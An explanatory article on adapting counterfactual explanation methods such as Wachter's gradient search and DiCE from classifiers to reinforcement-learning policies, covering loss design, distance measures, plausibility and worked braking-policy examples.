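# Adapting Supervised-Learning Counterfactual Methods (Wachter's Gradient Search and DiCE) to Reinforcement Learning

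## What counterfactual explanations and reinforcement learning policies are

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input to a machine-learning model would have had to differ for the model to give a different output. Researchers developed the idea for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples to label new ones. Two of the best-known methods are the gradient search that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017) and DiCE, which extends it to return several different counterfactuals at once. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error. The policy is a model that picks the agent's actions one after another in an environment.

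Few researchers have tried to explain policies in this way. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and found five that explain an action by constructing an altered state. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) reports that earlier work was limited to simplified settings such as grid puzzles and Atari games.

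### Changing the input to change the decision

In the standard example, a bank's model turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that the applicant would have received an offer with an income of £45,000. In the general form that Wachter and colleagues define, a model gave output p when certain variables had the values v1, v2 and so on, and would have given output p′ if those variables had taken the values v1′, v2′ and so on, with every other variable unchanged. The ideal counterfactual changes the values as little as possible, and so describes what philosophers call the closest possible world. Wachter and colleagues do not fix a measure of closeness. Philosophers have never agreed on one, and the right measure may vary from case to case.

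A counterfactual explanation describes the model's behavior and may not be true of the world. Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with a person who trusts someone for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust, because the person would not trust them otherwise, but it has no bearing on whether they deserve it. Similarly, a counterfactual for a driving agent can show which features its braking depends on without showing whether braking was good driving.

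Many counterfactuals usually fit a single case, so researchers have settled on a set of properties for choosing among them.

| Property | Meaning | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The model gives the wanted output for the altered input | The model approves the altered application |
| Proximity | The altered input lies close to the original | An income of £45,000 is better than one of £90,000 |
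| Sparsity | Few features change | Changing income alone is better than changing income, job and address |
| Plausibility | The altered input could occur | No applicant aged 25 has worked for 30 years |
| Actionability | The person can make the change | Income can rise, but country of origin cannot change |
| Diversity | The counterfactuals offered for one case differ from each other | One raises income, another lowers debt |
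| Recourse | A sequence of actions leads from the original to the altered input | Pay off a card, take a better-paid job, apply again |

The list of properties differs a little between authors. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022), the main survey of the subject, leaves out diversity, calls plausibility "data manifold closeness" and counts respect for cause and effect as a separate property. Diversity comes from a remark by Wachter and colleagues that several nearby counterfactuals may help a person more than the single nearest one. Comparing sparsity across papers takes care because several report it as the share of features that changed, so a lower figure is better.

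A counterfactual can meet most of these criteria and still give poor advice. In *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) give an example for a 40-year-old high-school graduate in a sales job, whom a classifier places in the lower of two income bands. They held sex, race and country fixed and allowed age only to rise, to 45 at most. The counterfactual changes his education to a Master's degree and his job to a white-collar one, which flips the prediction without breaking any of the constraints. But it leaves his age at 40, although going from a high-school diploma to a Master's degree takes years. Gajcin and Dusparic use almost the same case, a Master's degree with no change of age, to show why cause and effect matter.

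### States, actions and policies

Consider an agent that drives a car in a single lane and once a second either keeps its speed or brakes. These are its *actions*. The *state* is the set of features that describes the situation at that moment, here the car's own speed, the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. These probabilities reflect uncertainty about what the other driver will do. After each action, the environment returns a *reward*, a number that rates the immediate result, in this example 1 for a second at full speed, 0 for a second of braking and −100 for a collision.

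The agent learns to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, three seconds at full speed have a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A *policy*, written π, maps each state either to one action or to a probability for every action. The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

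Suppose the gap is 30 metres and the run has three seconds left. If the agent brakes now and then drives at full speed, the return is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. If it keeps its speed, it usually has to brake a second later, for a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81, but in one case out of twenty the car ahead stops short and the collision ends the run with a return of 1 − 90 = −89. The Q-value of keeping speed is therefore 0.95 × 1.81 − 0.05 × 89, or about −2.7, so an agent whose policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value brakes. With a gap of 60 metres and no danger of collision, keeping speed has a Q-value of 2.71 against 1.71 for braking, so under the same policy the agent keeps its speed.

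A counterfactual explanation of the braking is that the agent would have kept its speed if the gap had been 60 metres. The state with the 30-metre gap is the *factual state*, the one with the 60-metre gap is the *counterfactual state*, and keeping speed is the *target action*. A closer counterfactual probably exists, since the two Q-values must cross at some gap between 30 and 60 metres. A person could find it by hand in this small example, but most policies of practical interest are neural networks with many more inputs, so an algorithm has to search for counterfactuals.

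### Other work under the same name

Two other lines of research also join counterfactuals to reinforcement learning, and neither explains why a policy picked an action by changing its input.

One kind of counterfactual explanation looks at how a past run could have gone differently. Suppose a car has crashed, and someone wants to know whether braking two seconds earlier would have prevented it. Transition probabilities cannot answer this, because they describe what tends to happen, while the question is about one particular run. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) add a causal model that splits each transition into a fixed function and a random disturbance. They infer from the recorded run which disturbances probably occurred, then look for a sequence of actions that changes at most k of the recorded ones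 and would have led to a better outcome. They distinguish this from explaining why an agent chose an action. The answer also depends on an assumption about the causal model. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) stresses that the usual model is only one of many that fit the same process. Without such an assumption, the probability of a different outcome can often be anything from 0 to 1.

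The other line of work uses reinforcement learning as a tool for explaining classifiers. In *ReLAX* (Chen, Silvestri and colleagues, 2021), which the survey by Gajcin and Dusparic lists under its earlier name ReLACE, an agent edits a record one feature at a time. The state consists of the current record and a list of the features the agent has already changed. Each action picks a feature and the size of the change, and the run ends when the classifier's output flips. *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (2026) gives a small example. The agent raises one feature from 2 to 3, raises another from 0.8 to 0.9, and lowers a third from 5 to 4, at which point the predicted class changes from 0 to 1 and the agent receives its reward. Samoilescu and colleagues instead train a network that produces a finished counterfactual in one pass. All this work explains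 the classifier and does not try to explain why the agent made its edits.

### Why the methods seem to carry over

A policy network outwardly resembles a classifier, since it takes in features and outputs one item from a fixed list. The only change needed to the definition by Wachter and colleagues is to replace "class" with "action", so a counterfactual is valid if the policy picks the target action in the altered state. Gajcin and Dusparic acknowledge the similarity and point out that researchers have already adapted other explanation methods from classifiers to policies with little change, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced an output.

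They also name four differences between supervised and reinforcement learning, and illustrate three of them with a grid puzzle. An agent must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour, and some squares are ice, which carries a small risk of a large penalty. First, states in reinforcement learning depend on one another, whereas supervised learning treats its examples as independent. The agent moves right partly because it picked up the blue key earlier. Second, each move is one step in a sequence, whereas a classifier's prediction stands alone. The agent also moves right to reach the blue lock. Third, an action can have causes other than the features of the state. The agent crosses the ice because it puts speed before safety. Fourth, reinforcement learning has no training set of the supervised kind, which many counterfactual methods use as their source of realistic inputs.

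The past affects a policy, as defined above, only through the current state. Picking up the blue key can affect the next move only if the state records which key the agent holds. In that case, "had it held the green key" is an ordinary change of feature, which methods for classifiers already make. The sequence of moves matters more for determining whether the agent can get from one state to the other, and how many moves that takes. The distance between the states' features measures neither.

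Causes other than features are harder to fit in. Gajcin and Dusparic respond by widening two words in the original definition, "variable" (what changes) and "score" (the output that changes with it). In their scheme a variable can be:

- a feature of the state;
- the agent's current goal, as when a taxi takes a detour to collect a second passenger;
- its preference among objectives, such as speed and safety;
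- an outside event, such as a blocked road;
- a social or legal expectation placed on the agent.

The score can be a single action, a plan or a whole policy. Passengers in a self-driving car are more likely to ask why it took one route over another than why it turned its wheel by two degrees. Combining the five kinds of variable with the three kinds of score gives fifteen kinds of counterfactual. A direct transfer of Wachter's method or DiCE covers only one of these, in which changing the features changes an action.

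Gajcin makes the case for the wider scheme in an interview, AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022). In Gajcin's example, a car fails to slow down and causes an accident. The useful explanation is that it would have braked had it preferred safety to speed, and no change to the features of the road can express that. The example is convincing, but a search over inputs cannot produce this explanation for the driving agent above, whose only inputs are two speeds and a gap. The agent's preference came from the rewards during training and is now encoded in the network's weights. To vary it, a developer must either train a second policy or train one from the start that takes the preference as an extra input, which a search can then change like any other feature.

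### "Had it been" and "if it becomes"

Psychologists distinguish counterfactual thoughts, about how the past could have gone differently, from prefactual thoughts, about how the future might. *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* (Huang, Xie and Chen, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who has just missed a train. The counterfactual thought is "If I hadn't gotten caught in that traffic jam, I would have arrived", and the prefactual one is that leaving home earlier next time will get the traveller there on time. Only the prefactual thought changes something the traveller can control, the departure time. According to *Improving Physical Task Performance with Counterfactual and Prefactual Thinking*, a prefactual links an outcome to an action that someone might take, which makes it more than a prediction.

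The distinction between past and future changes hardly matters for a loan model. "Had your income been higher, the bank would have approved the loan" and "if your income rises, the bank will approve the next one" rest on the same calculation, because the model makes one prediction and does not represent time. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same observation about semifactuals, which describe changes that would have left the outcome as it was. A farmer might learn that more fertiliser in past weeks would not have raised the yield, or that more in the coming weeks will not raise it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a model of a process over time.

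With a policy, the two readings need different searches. Gajcin and Dusparic's own method, *RACCER* (2023), searched only forward from the current state, and they left past decisions to later work. Gajcin and colleagues have since built both directions into EARL, a software library for explaining policies. Its RACCER-Advance method starts from the current state and searches for future actions that lead to a state where the policy decides differently. In the driving example, the agent could brake for a few seconds until the gap has grown to 60 metres, after which it would keep its speed. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and searches for other actions the agent could have taken. In the same example, the gap would be 60 metres by now if the agent had braked earlier. A search over features alone returns the 60-metre gap without the actions that lead to it, so a user cannot tell whether the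 agent could have reached that gap or still could.

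## How Wachter's method and DiCE find a counterfactual

Wachter's method and DiCE both search over features alone, using a procedure adapted from neural network training. Training adjusts a network's weights to minimize a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead.

### Wachter's loss and how the search lowers it

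The loss that they minimise is

L(x′) = λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original input, x′ the altered one, f(x′) the model's output for the altered input and y′ the output the user wants. The first term shrinks as the output approaches y′. The second term is the distance from the original, and λ sets how much the first counts against the second. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a small change in each feature, and moves x′ a little way in a direction that lowers the loss.

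Formally, Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ that minimises the maximum of the loss over λ. Unless f(x′) equals y′, the loss grows without limit as λ increases, so the formula requires the output to match the target exactly. In practice, they solve for x′, raise λ, and repeat until the output is close enough to the target.

The loan example shows why λ has to rise. Suppose the bank's score is the applicant's income in thousands of pounds divided by 60, and it approves anyone with a score of at least 0.75. An applicant on £30,000 has a score of 0.5 and needs £45,000. Suppose also that the distance is the change in income divided by £10,000. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, in thousands of pounds,

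x′ = 45 − 180/λ

for any λ above 12. With λ at 12 or below, the loss is lowest when the income does not change at all. At λ = 36 the answer is £40,000, at 180 it is £44,000 and at 1,800 it is £44,900. A low λ therefore produces an income close to the original that would not get the loan. A very high λ from the start has the opposite drawback, since the distance then carries so little weight that the search can settle on a distant input merely because it has the right output.

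Papers differ on which term of the loss λ multiplies. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) puts λ on the distance term but still describes a search that increases λ. In that form, increasing λ would pull x′ back towards the original, so an implementation would have to lower λ instead.

When the model is a neural network, the loss can have many local minima, points where no small change to the input lowers the loss although a better input exists further away. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search several times from random values of x′ and keep the best result. They also suggest showing users the other minima as alternative explanations. They used ADAM, a standard optimiser for training networks, and found that the choice of optimiser hardly mattered.

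### The search does not run over a dataset

Secondary accounts differ on where this search takes place. Gajcin and Dusparic write that it minimises the loss over instances in the dataset. *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes the method's counterfactuals as training samples.

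In the original paper, Wachter and colleagues search the whole input space rather than a fixed list of records. They call x′ a synthetic data point, start it at random values and move it by gradient steps, which would be impossible if x′ had to be an existing record. One of their counterfactuals gives a student a race of 0.3, in a dataset that codes race as 0 or 1. They use the data only to measure how much each feature varies and, in one experiment, to limit features to their range in the training set. The search can therefore return implausible inputs that could never occur, which a search over existing records would rule out.

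### Choosing the distance

Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the changes in all features, after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD is the median distance of the values from their own median. For incomes of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 100 thousand, the median is 30, the distances are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 70, and the MAD is 10. The more common standard deviation is about 29 for the same incomes but would be about 7 without the highest earner, so a single outlier can distort it badly. Dividing by the MAD penalizes a change less in a feature that varies a lot than in one that hardly varies.

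Adding absolute changes also favours sparsity. Squaring the changes would make the distance smaller for ten small changes than for one large change of the same total size. The distance is the same for both when it uses absolute values, so the search tends to concentrate the change in the few features that affect the output most.

Wachter and colleagues compared distances on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), their score in the entrance exam (LSAT) and their race. They asked what would give each student an average predicted grade. The results for two of the five students they list show how much depends on the distance:

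| Distance | Student with GPA 3.7, LSAT 48.0 | Student with GPA 2.7, LSAT 18.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, no scaling | GPA −1.6, LSAT 45.9 | GPA 8.4, LSAT 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | GPA 3.5, LSAT 33.1 | GPA 2.9, LSAT 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | GPA 3.7, LSAT 32.4 | GPA 2.7, LSAT 34.9 |

GPAs have a much smaller range than exam scores, but without scaling, a change of one grade point adds as much to the distance as a change of one exam point, so the search returns impossible grades. With the recommended distance, the GPA does not change.

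Whichever distance is used, the search can give race a fractional value, even though it is coded as 0 or 1. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result. Both black students in the sample then received counterfactuals in which they were white, which showed that the prediction depended on race. This method scales poorly because a model with n yes-or-no features would need up to 2ⁿ searches.

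The same search, with a different distance, produces adversarial examples, which are inputs that flip a classifier's output through changes too small for a person to notice. Wachter and colleagues note that adversarial images seem to lie just outside the space of real images. They conclude that researchers need a better description of that space before they can rely on counterfactuals for images.

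### DiCE's loss

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built DiCE to produce k counterfactuals, c₁ to cₖ, in a single search. It minimises

(1/k) Σᵢ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first two terms play the same roles as in Wachter's loss, averaged over the k counterfactuals. The third rewards differences among them.

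For the first term, Mothilal and colleagues replace the squared error with a *hinge loss*:

yloss = max(0, 1 − z · logit(f(c)))

The logit is the model's raw output before its conversion to a probability, and z is 1 if the user wants class 1 and −1 if the user wants class 0. If the user wants class 1, the hinge loss is 1 at a logit of 0, where the probability is 0.5. It falls to zero at a logit of 1, where the probability is about 0.73, and stays at zero for higher logits. A squared error would keep pushing the probability towards 1 long after the class had flipped, which would require larger changes to the input. With other losses, Mothilal and colleagues had seen features such as income reach their maximum values, and the hinge loss prevented this.

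The diversity term uses a k × k matrix K whose entry in row i and column j is 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). An entry is 1 if the two counterfactuals coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart. For two counterfactuals at distance δ, the diagonal entries are 1 and the other two are 1/(1 + δ), so

det(K) = 1 − 1/(1 + δ)²

The determinant is 0 at δ = 0, 0.75 at δ = 1 and about 0.94 at δ = 3. Most of the increase comes from the first unit of distance, and the determinant never exceeds 1. With three or more counterfactuals, a single pair of duplicates makes the determinant zero because the matrix has two identical rows. An average of the pairwise distances could still be high with two duplicates and one distant outlier.

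Diversity competes with proximity in DiCE's loss. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1 after trying a grid of values. If one of two counterfactuals is at the nearest valid point and the other can move only directly away from the original, each unit the second moves adds 0.25 to the proximity term. The first unit raises the determinant by 0.75 and the next by only 0.14, and the total loss is lowest when the two are exactly 1 apart.

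### Categories, limits and sparsity

For continuous features, DiCE uses Wachter's distance, averaged over the features. For categorical features such as occupation, it uses the share of features that changed. Mothilal and colleagues considered basing the categorical distance on how common each category is, but decided that frequency is a poor guide to how hard a change is to make. A new degree, for example, is hard to get however many people have one.

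Gradient descent needs continuous inputs, so DiCE represents an occupation feature with four categories as four numbers, with a 1 for the person's own category and a 0 for each of the others. During the search, these numbers can take any value between 0 and 1, and a heavy penalty keeps their sum at 1. After the search, DiCE picks the category with the largest number. This avoids a separate search for every combination of categories, but the final pick may return the prediction to its original class.

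Users can limit the search by giving a range for a feature, such as an income of at most 200,000, or by listing the features that may change. DiCE starts from random values and runs for up to 5,000 steps, stopping earlier if the loss has converged and the counterfactuals are valid.

DiCE handles sparsity in a final step because the number of changed features is non-convex, and Mothilal and colleagues chose to keep it out of the loss. This step restores continuous features that changed by less than a threshold to their original values, one by one, as long as the new class holds. The threshold for each feature is its MAD or the tenth percentile of its deviations from the median, whichever is smaller. The step skips categorical features, so an unnecessary change of occupation, for example, can remain.

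All this requires a model with a gradient. The DiCE library also contains three methods that need only the model's outputs, so results for "DiCE" can come from quite different algorithms. InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE* recommends these three for models without a gradient. The first samples points at random. The second is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidates and keeps the best. The third searches a dataset using a k-d tree, an index for finding nearest neighbours. According to InterpretML's *dice_ml.explainer_interfaces package*, it looks up the nearest data points in the desired class.

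### How well DiCE worked

Mothilal and colleagues tested the gradient version of DiCE on 500 random cases, using four datasets on income, bail and credit with 5 to 20 features. The models were small neural networks with accuracies between 66% and 82%. They compared DiCE with random restarts of Wachter's search and with the same loss without the diversity term.

Nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid, whether it generated one or ten. The alternatives did well when generating one, but the share that were valid fell as the number rose. On the bail data, with ten counterfactuals per person, most of those from random restarts were duplicates or invalid. On LendingClub, one of the credit datasets, DiCE's counterfactuals differed from each other in their continuous features by up to eleven times as much as the alternatives' did. They were also further from the original input, with proximity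 up to about 30% worse for categorical features.

The validity figures somewhat overstate DiCE's advantage because part of the gap reflects a difference in diversity. Mothilal and colleagues count only unique counterfactuals, so a method that finds the same valid one ten times scores 10%.

The DiCE paper also tested whether counterfactuals convey how the model behaves near the original input. A simple classifier stood in for a human reader. It saw only the original input and its counterfactuals, and gave each new point the label of the nearest one. It was compared with LIME, which fits a linear model to 5,000 samples around the input. On the income data, with four counterfactuals and test points close to the original, the classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 0.44, against 0.19 for LIME. But counterfactuals from the methods without a diversity term did about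 as well, except on LendingClub. The test therefore supports using counterfactuals but gives little reason to think that diverse ones are more informative.

DiCE can produce infeasible counterfactuals. On the income data, nearly 80% of its counterfactuals changed the person's education, and more than a third of these changes were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without increasing the person's age. For people with advanced degrees, almost half of the education changes were infeasible, since many lowered the person's education. Mothilal and colleagues added a filter that discards counterfactuals if they break user-supplied rules, and left building such rules into the search to later work.

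Later tests are less favourable to DiCE. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), its average validity with default settings was at least 96% on three datasets, but ranged from 68% to 99% on hospital triage data. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) found that DiCE's counterfactuals were almost always valid but sometimes unlike anything in the data. On a credit-card dataset, DiCE's counterfactuals required changes five to six times as long as those of the paper's own method, which moves towards the other class in small steps.

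### Three repairs for plausibility

Neither loss contains a term for plausibility, and three later methods supply one in different ways:

- REVISE, by Joshi and colleagues, runs the gradient search in the latent space of a generative model, a compressed representation learned from the data, and converts the result back into features.
- FACE, by Poyiadzi and colleagues, accepts only real data points as counterfactuals and chooses the one with the shortest path to it through densely populated regions of the data.
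- Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, treat closeness to real data as a separate objective beside validity, proximity and sparsity, and use a genetic algorithm to find counterfactuals with different trade-offs.

These repairs also have limits. For one credit-card customer, REVISE proposed a highest bill over six months of 1,549 and a most recent bill of 2,060, a contradiction that Joshi and colleagues point out themselves. In the *Simple Steps to Success* comparison, FACE succeeded in only about half of the credit-card cases.

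Plausibility also depends on the model. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) generated counterfactuals while training a classifier, and penalised the classifier when its counterfactuals did not resemble real examples of the target class. This reduced the counterfactuals' implausibility by up to 90% without changing the method for finding them.

### What both methods take for granted

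Altmeyer and colleagues note that most later methods minimise some variation of Wachter's loss by gradient descent. Researchers also still extend DiCE, for instance in *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026). These later methods rely on several of the same assumptions as the originals, which usually hold for a table of loan applications.

Both methods need either access to the model's gradient or a model that can be queried with little compute. A single DiCE explanation can take 5,000 steps, each of which evaluates the model on all k candidates. Mothilal and colleagues also assume a fixed model with two classes, so the hinge loss must be redefined for a policy with more than two actions.

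Both methods also need features on comparable scales. Dividing by the MAD achieves this for quantities like income, but the MAD is zero for any feature that has the same value in more than half of the data, such as a yes-or-no flag that is rarely set. The distance formula then divides by zero, so the developer has to choose a weight by hand.

The MAD is calculated from a dataset, which DiCE also uses to set its sparsity thresholds. The three repairs depend on data even more, since each uses it to judge what is plausible. A policy comes without a training set, so a developer would have to build one from rollouts, which are recorded runs of the policy. The scales and plausibility standards would then depend on which runs the developer included.

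The last assumption is that features are independent of each other, and that instances are too. Wachter and colleagues admit that treating features as independent is naive, but argue that an accurate causal model is very hard to build. They add that people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their records, and that such errors are plausibly independent. This second argument does not apply to counterfactuals used as advice, as the ones that add a degree without adding years show. Both losses also treat instances as independent, because they compare an altered input only with the original and with other altered versions of it, never with the inputs that came before or after. FACE connects data points to each other, but Poyiadzi and colleagues define its paths for points drawn independently from one distribution, and the successive states of a rollout are not drawn that way.

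## Applying the gradient search directly to a policy network

The most direct way to explain a policy with either method is to leave the search alone and put the policy in place of the classifier. The search then changes the state a little at a time until the policy picks another action. Most parts of the two losses carry over with a change of name:

| Part of the method | For a classifier | For a policy |
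|---|---|---|
| Original input x | A record, such as a loan application | The factual state s |
| Altered input x′ | An altered record | The counterfactual state s′ |
| Model output f | The probability of a class | The probabilities of the actions, their Q-values, or the action itself if it is a continuous quantity |
| Wanted output y′ | A class | The target action a′, or a range of actions |
| Output term | Squared error (Wachter) or hinge loss (DiCE) | Cross-entropy, a hinge on Q-values, or the distance to a range |
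| Distance | Changes divided by each feature's spread in the training data | Changes divided by each feature's spread in rollouts |
| Diversity (DiCE only) | A determinant | The same determinant |
| Features that must not change | Country of origin | Anything the environment fixes, such as the position of a goal |

The last row follows Gajcin and Dusparic, who point out that the state may include the goal's coordinates even though the environment's rules don't allow the goal to be moved. The output term needs the most redesign.

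### An output term for actions

Wachter's squared error depends on the size of the output, but action numbers are only labels. Suppose a driving policy codes keeping speed as 0, braking as 1 and changing lane as 2, and the target is braking. The number of the chosen action jumps from one value to another, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. A developer could get a usable gradient by averaging the action numbers, weighted by their probabilities. But a policy that keeps its speed half the time and changes lane the other half has an average of exactly 1, so the squared error would be zero even though the policy never brakes.

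Squared error on the probability p of the target action avoids this problem but works badly when the policy is confident in a different action. If p is 0.001, a small increase in the network's raw score for braking lowers the squared error (1 − p)² at a rate of 2p(1 − p)², or about 0.002. The distance term outweighs such a small gradient unless λ is very large. Cross-entropy, −log p, falls at a rate of 1 − p, or 0.999, about 500 times as fast.

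If the network outputs Q-values, raising the Q-value of the target action is not enough, because an emptier road may raise the Q-values of all actions together. The search has to raise the margin between the target action and its best rival:

m(s′) = Q(s′, a′) − max Q(s′, a), taken over all actions a other than a′

The hinge loss is then max(0, κ − m(s′)), where κ is the margin the developer requires. DiCE's κ of 1 corresponds to a fixed probability for a classifier, but Q-values are measured in units of reward, so a margin of 1 has no fixed meaning. If a developer multiplied every reward by 100, the best policy would stay the same, but a margin of 1 would be a hundredth as large relative to the Q-values. With a κ of 0, the target action only has to tie with the best other action, and a tiny positive κ breaks the tie.

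The search can also run without a specific target action. Gajcin and colleagues explained a policy that moves bicycles between five stations in a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. Each action specifies a source, a destination and a number of bikes, up to ten. Because there are so many possible actions, they accepted any state in which the policy's action changed. This condition is easier to satisfy, but it treats moving six bikes instead of five as a different decision.

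When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, almost any change to the state changes the action slightly. A counterfactual therefore has to change the action by at least a threshold τ, with a hinge loss of max(0, τ − |f(s′) − f(s)|). In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, Remman and Lekkas (2025) instead require the action to fall within a given range. Their loss is zero inside the range and otherwise equals the distance to the nearer limit. If the policy sets several quantities at once, such as speed and turning rate, the total is the sum of the losses for each quantity.

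A stochastic policy samples its action from its output probabilities. If it brakes with probability 0.27 in some state, the agent already brakes on about one visit in four, so it might have braked without any change to the state. The developer must therefore decide whether a valid counterfactual has to make braking the most probable action or raise its probability above some threshold.

### A braking policy worked through

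Consider a driving policy simpler than the earlier one, with only two inputs: the gap d to the car ahead, in metres, and the closing speed v, in metres per second. Suppose that

Q(brake) − Q(keep) = 0.4v − 0.1d

With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the margin is 2 − 3 = −1, so the agent keeps its speed. A user wants to know what would have made it brake. The two Q-values are equal when the gap is four times the closing speed, that is, when the cars are four seconds from contact. Suppose the scales are 10 metres for the gap and 2 metres per second for the closing speed.

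| Counterfactual | Gap | Closing speed | Sum of scaled changes | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the gap only | 20 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Change the closing speed only | 30 | 7.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Change both | 23.9 | 5.98 | 1.10 | 0.78 |

With Wachter's recommended distance, the sum of scaled absolute changes, the best answer is a gap of 20 metres. Shortening the gap by one scaled unit raises the margin by 1, while raising the closing speed by the same amount adds only 0.8, so changing only the gap requires the least total change. With the straight-line distance, the best answer changes both features.

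The search reaches the first answer indirectly. With a hinge loss (κ = 0, λ = 2) and small gradient descent steps in scaled units, both features change at first, and the action flips at a gap of about 23.2 metres and a closing speed of about 5.8. The distance term then pulls the state back each time it crosses the boundary, and the state moves along the boundary until the closing speed returns to 5 and the gap is 20. A search that stopped at the first flip would return a state with both features changed, even though changing the gap alone is enough.

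With cross-entropy, the gap keeps shrinking as λ rises above about 1.4. Suppose the policy is stochastic and brakes with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin. The probability starts at 0.27, and for any λ above that threshold the loss is lowest where it equals 1 − 1/λ. At λ = 2 the probability is 0.5 and the gap is 20 metres. At λ = 4 they are 0.75 and 9 metres, and at λ = 10 they are 0.9 and an impossible −2 metres. If the target were a probability of 1, Wachter's procedure of raising λ until the output is close to its target would therefore shrink the gap too far, so the developer should stop raising λ once the action flips. With the hinge loss and κ = 0, every λ above 1 gives the same 20 metres. DiCE's margin of 1 would move the answer to 10 metres, although this agent brakes at any gap shorter than 20.

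If a user asks DiCE for two counterfactuals, with its usual weights and κ = 0, the total loss is lowest for the first two rows of the table: the agent would have braked at a gap of 20 metres, or at a closing speed of 7.5. The scaled distance between them is 1 + 1.25 = 2.25, so the determinant is 1 − 1/3.25², or about 0.905. (DiCE averages distances over features, which lowers the determinant to 0.78 but leads to the same pair.)

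### Noise in images

The braking policy has two inputs, each meaningful on its own, while policies that play Atari games take in pixels. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) explain agents whose input is four monochrome frames of 80 by 80 pixels, or 25,600 numbers between 0 and 1.

With so many inputs, a gradient search can flip the action without moving a ship or removing a bullet. Suppose the margin is again −1, and that changing any one pixel all the way from black to white, or the reverse, raises it by 0.01. The search can flip the action by changing every pixel by 1/256, about one shade of grey, which nobody would notice, or by switching 100 scattered pixels completely. The sum of absolute changes is 100 in both cases, so small differences in the pixels' influence are enough to favour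 the scattered pixels. The sum of squared changes is 0.4 for the invisible change and 100 for the scattered pixels, so it favours the invisible one.

Olson and colleagues got both outcomes when they tried the Contrastive Explanation Method, which Dhurandhar and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2018. Like Wachter's search, it looks for a small change to the input that flips the output, and it penalises both absolute and squared changes. Olson and colleagues treated the pixels as features and searched extensively for good settings, but the resulting images either looked identical to the original or contained obvious "snow". They had wanted to use the method as a baseline in a study with human participants, but judged the images too poor. They attribute the poor results to the difficulty of tuning the method on images with so many pixels, so some other setting might still work.

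Such a search increases the policy's probability for the target action, but that probability can't be used to detect the failure. Olson and colleagues warn that it can be high for images that people immediately recognise as fake, and for images with changes too small to see.

In *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023) claim that Wachter's search produces adversarial noise on high-resolution images in general, citing earlier work on adversarial attacks. They moved the search from pixels to a simplified copy of the policy, while Olson and colleagues moved it to a latent space.

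### Whether an adversarial example is a counterfactual

Researchers disagree about whether noise that flips a decision is a bad counterfactual or something else. Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", but one that uses an unsuitable distance measure and produces an input that could not occur. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) agree that the two are formally equivalent but consider neither difference essential. They argue that an unsuitable distance measure still produces a possible explanation, if a less relevant one, and that adversarial inputs can occur, because attackers can use them in the real world. They think the essential difference is what the inputs mean. A bank can tell an applicant about a change in income, but nobody can describe a change to thousands of separate pixels in words that another person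 would understand.

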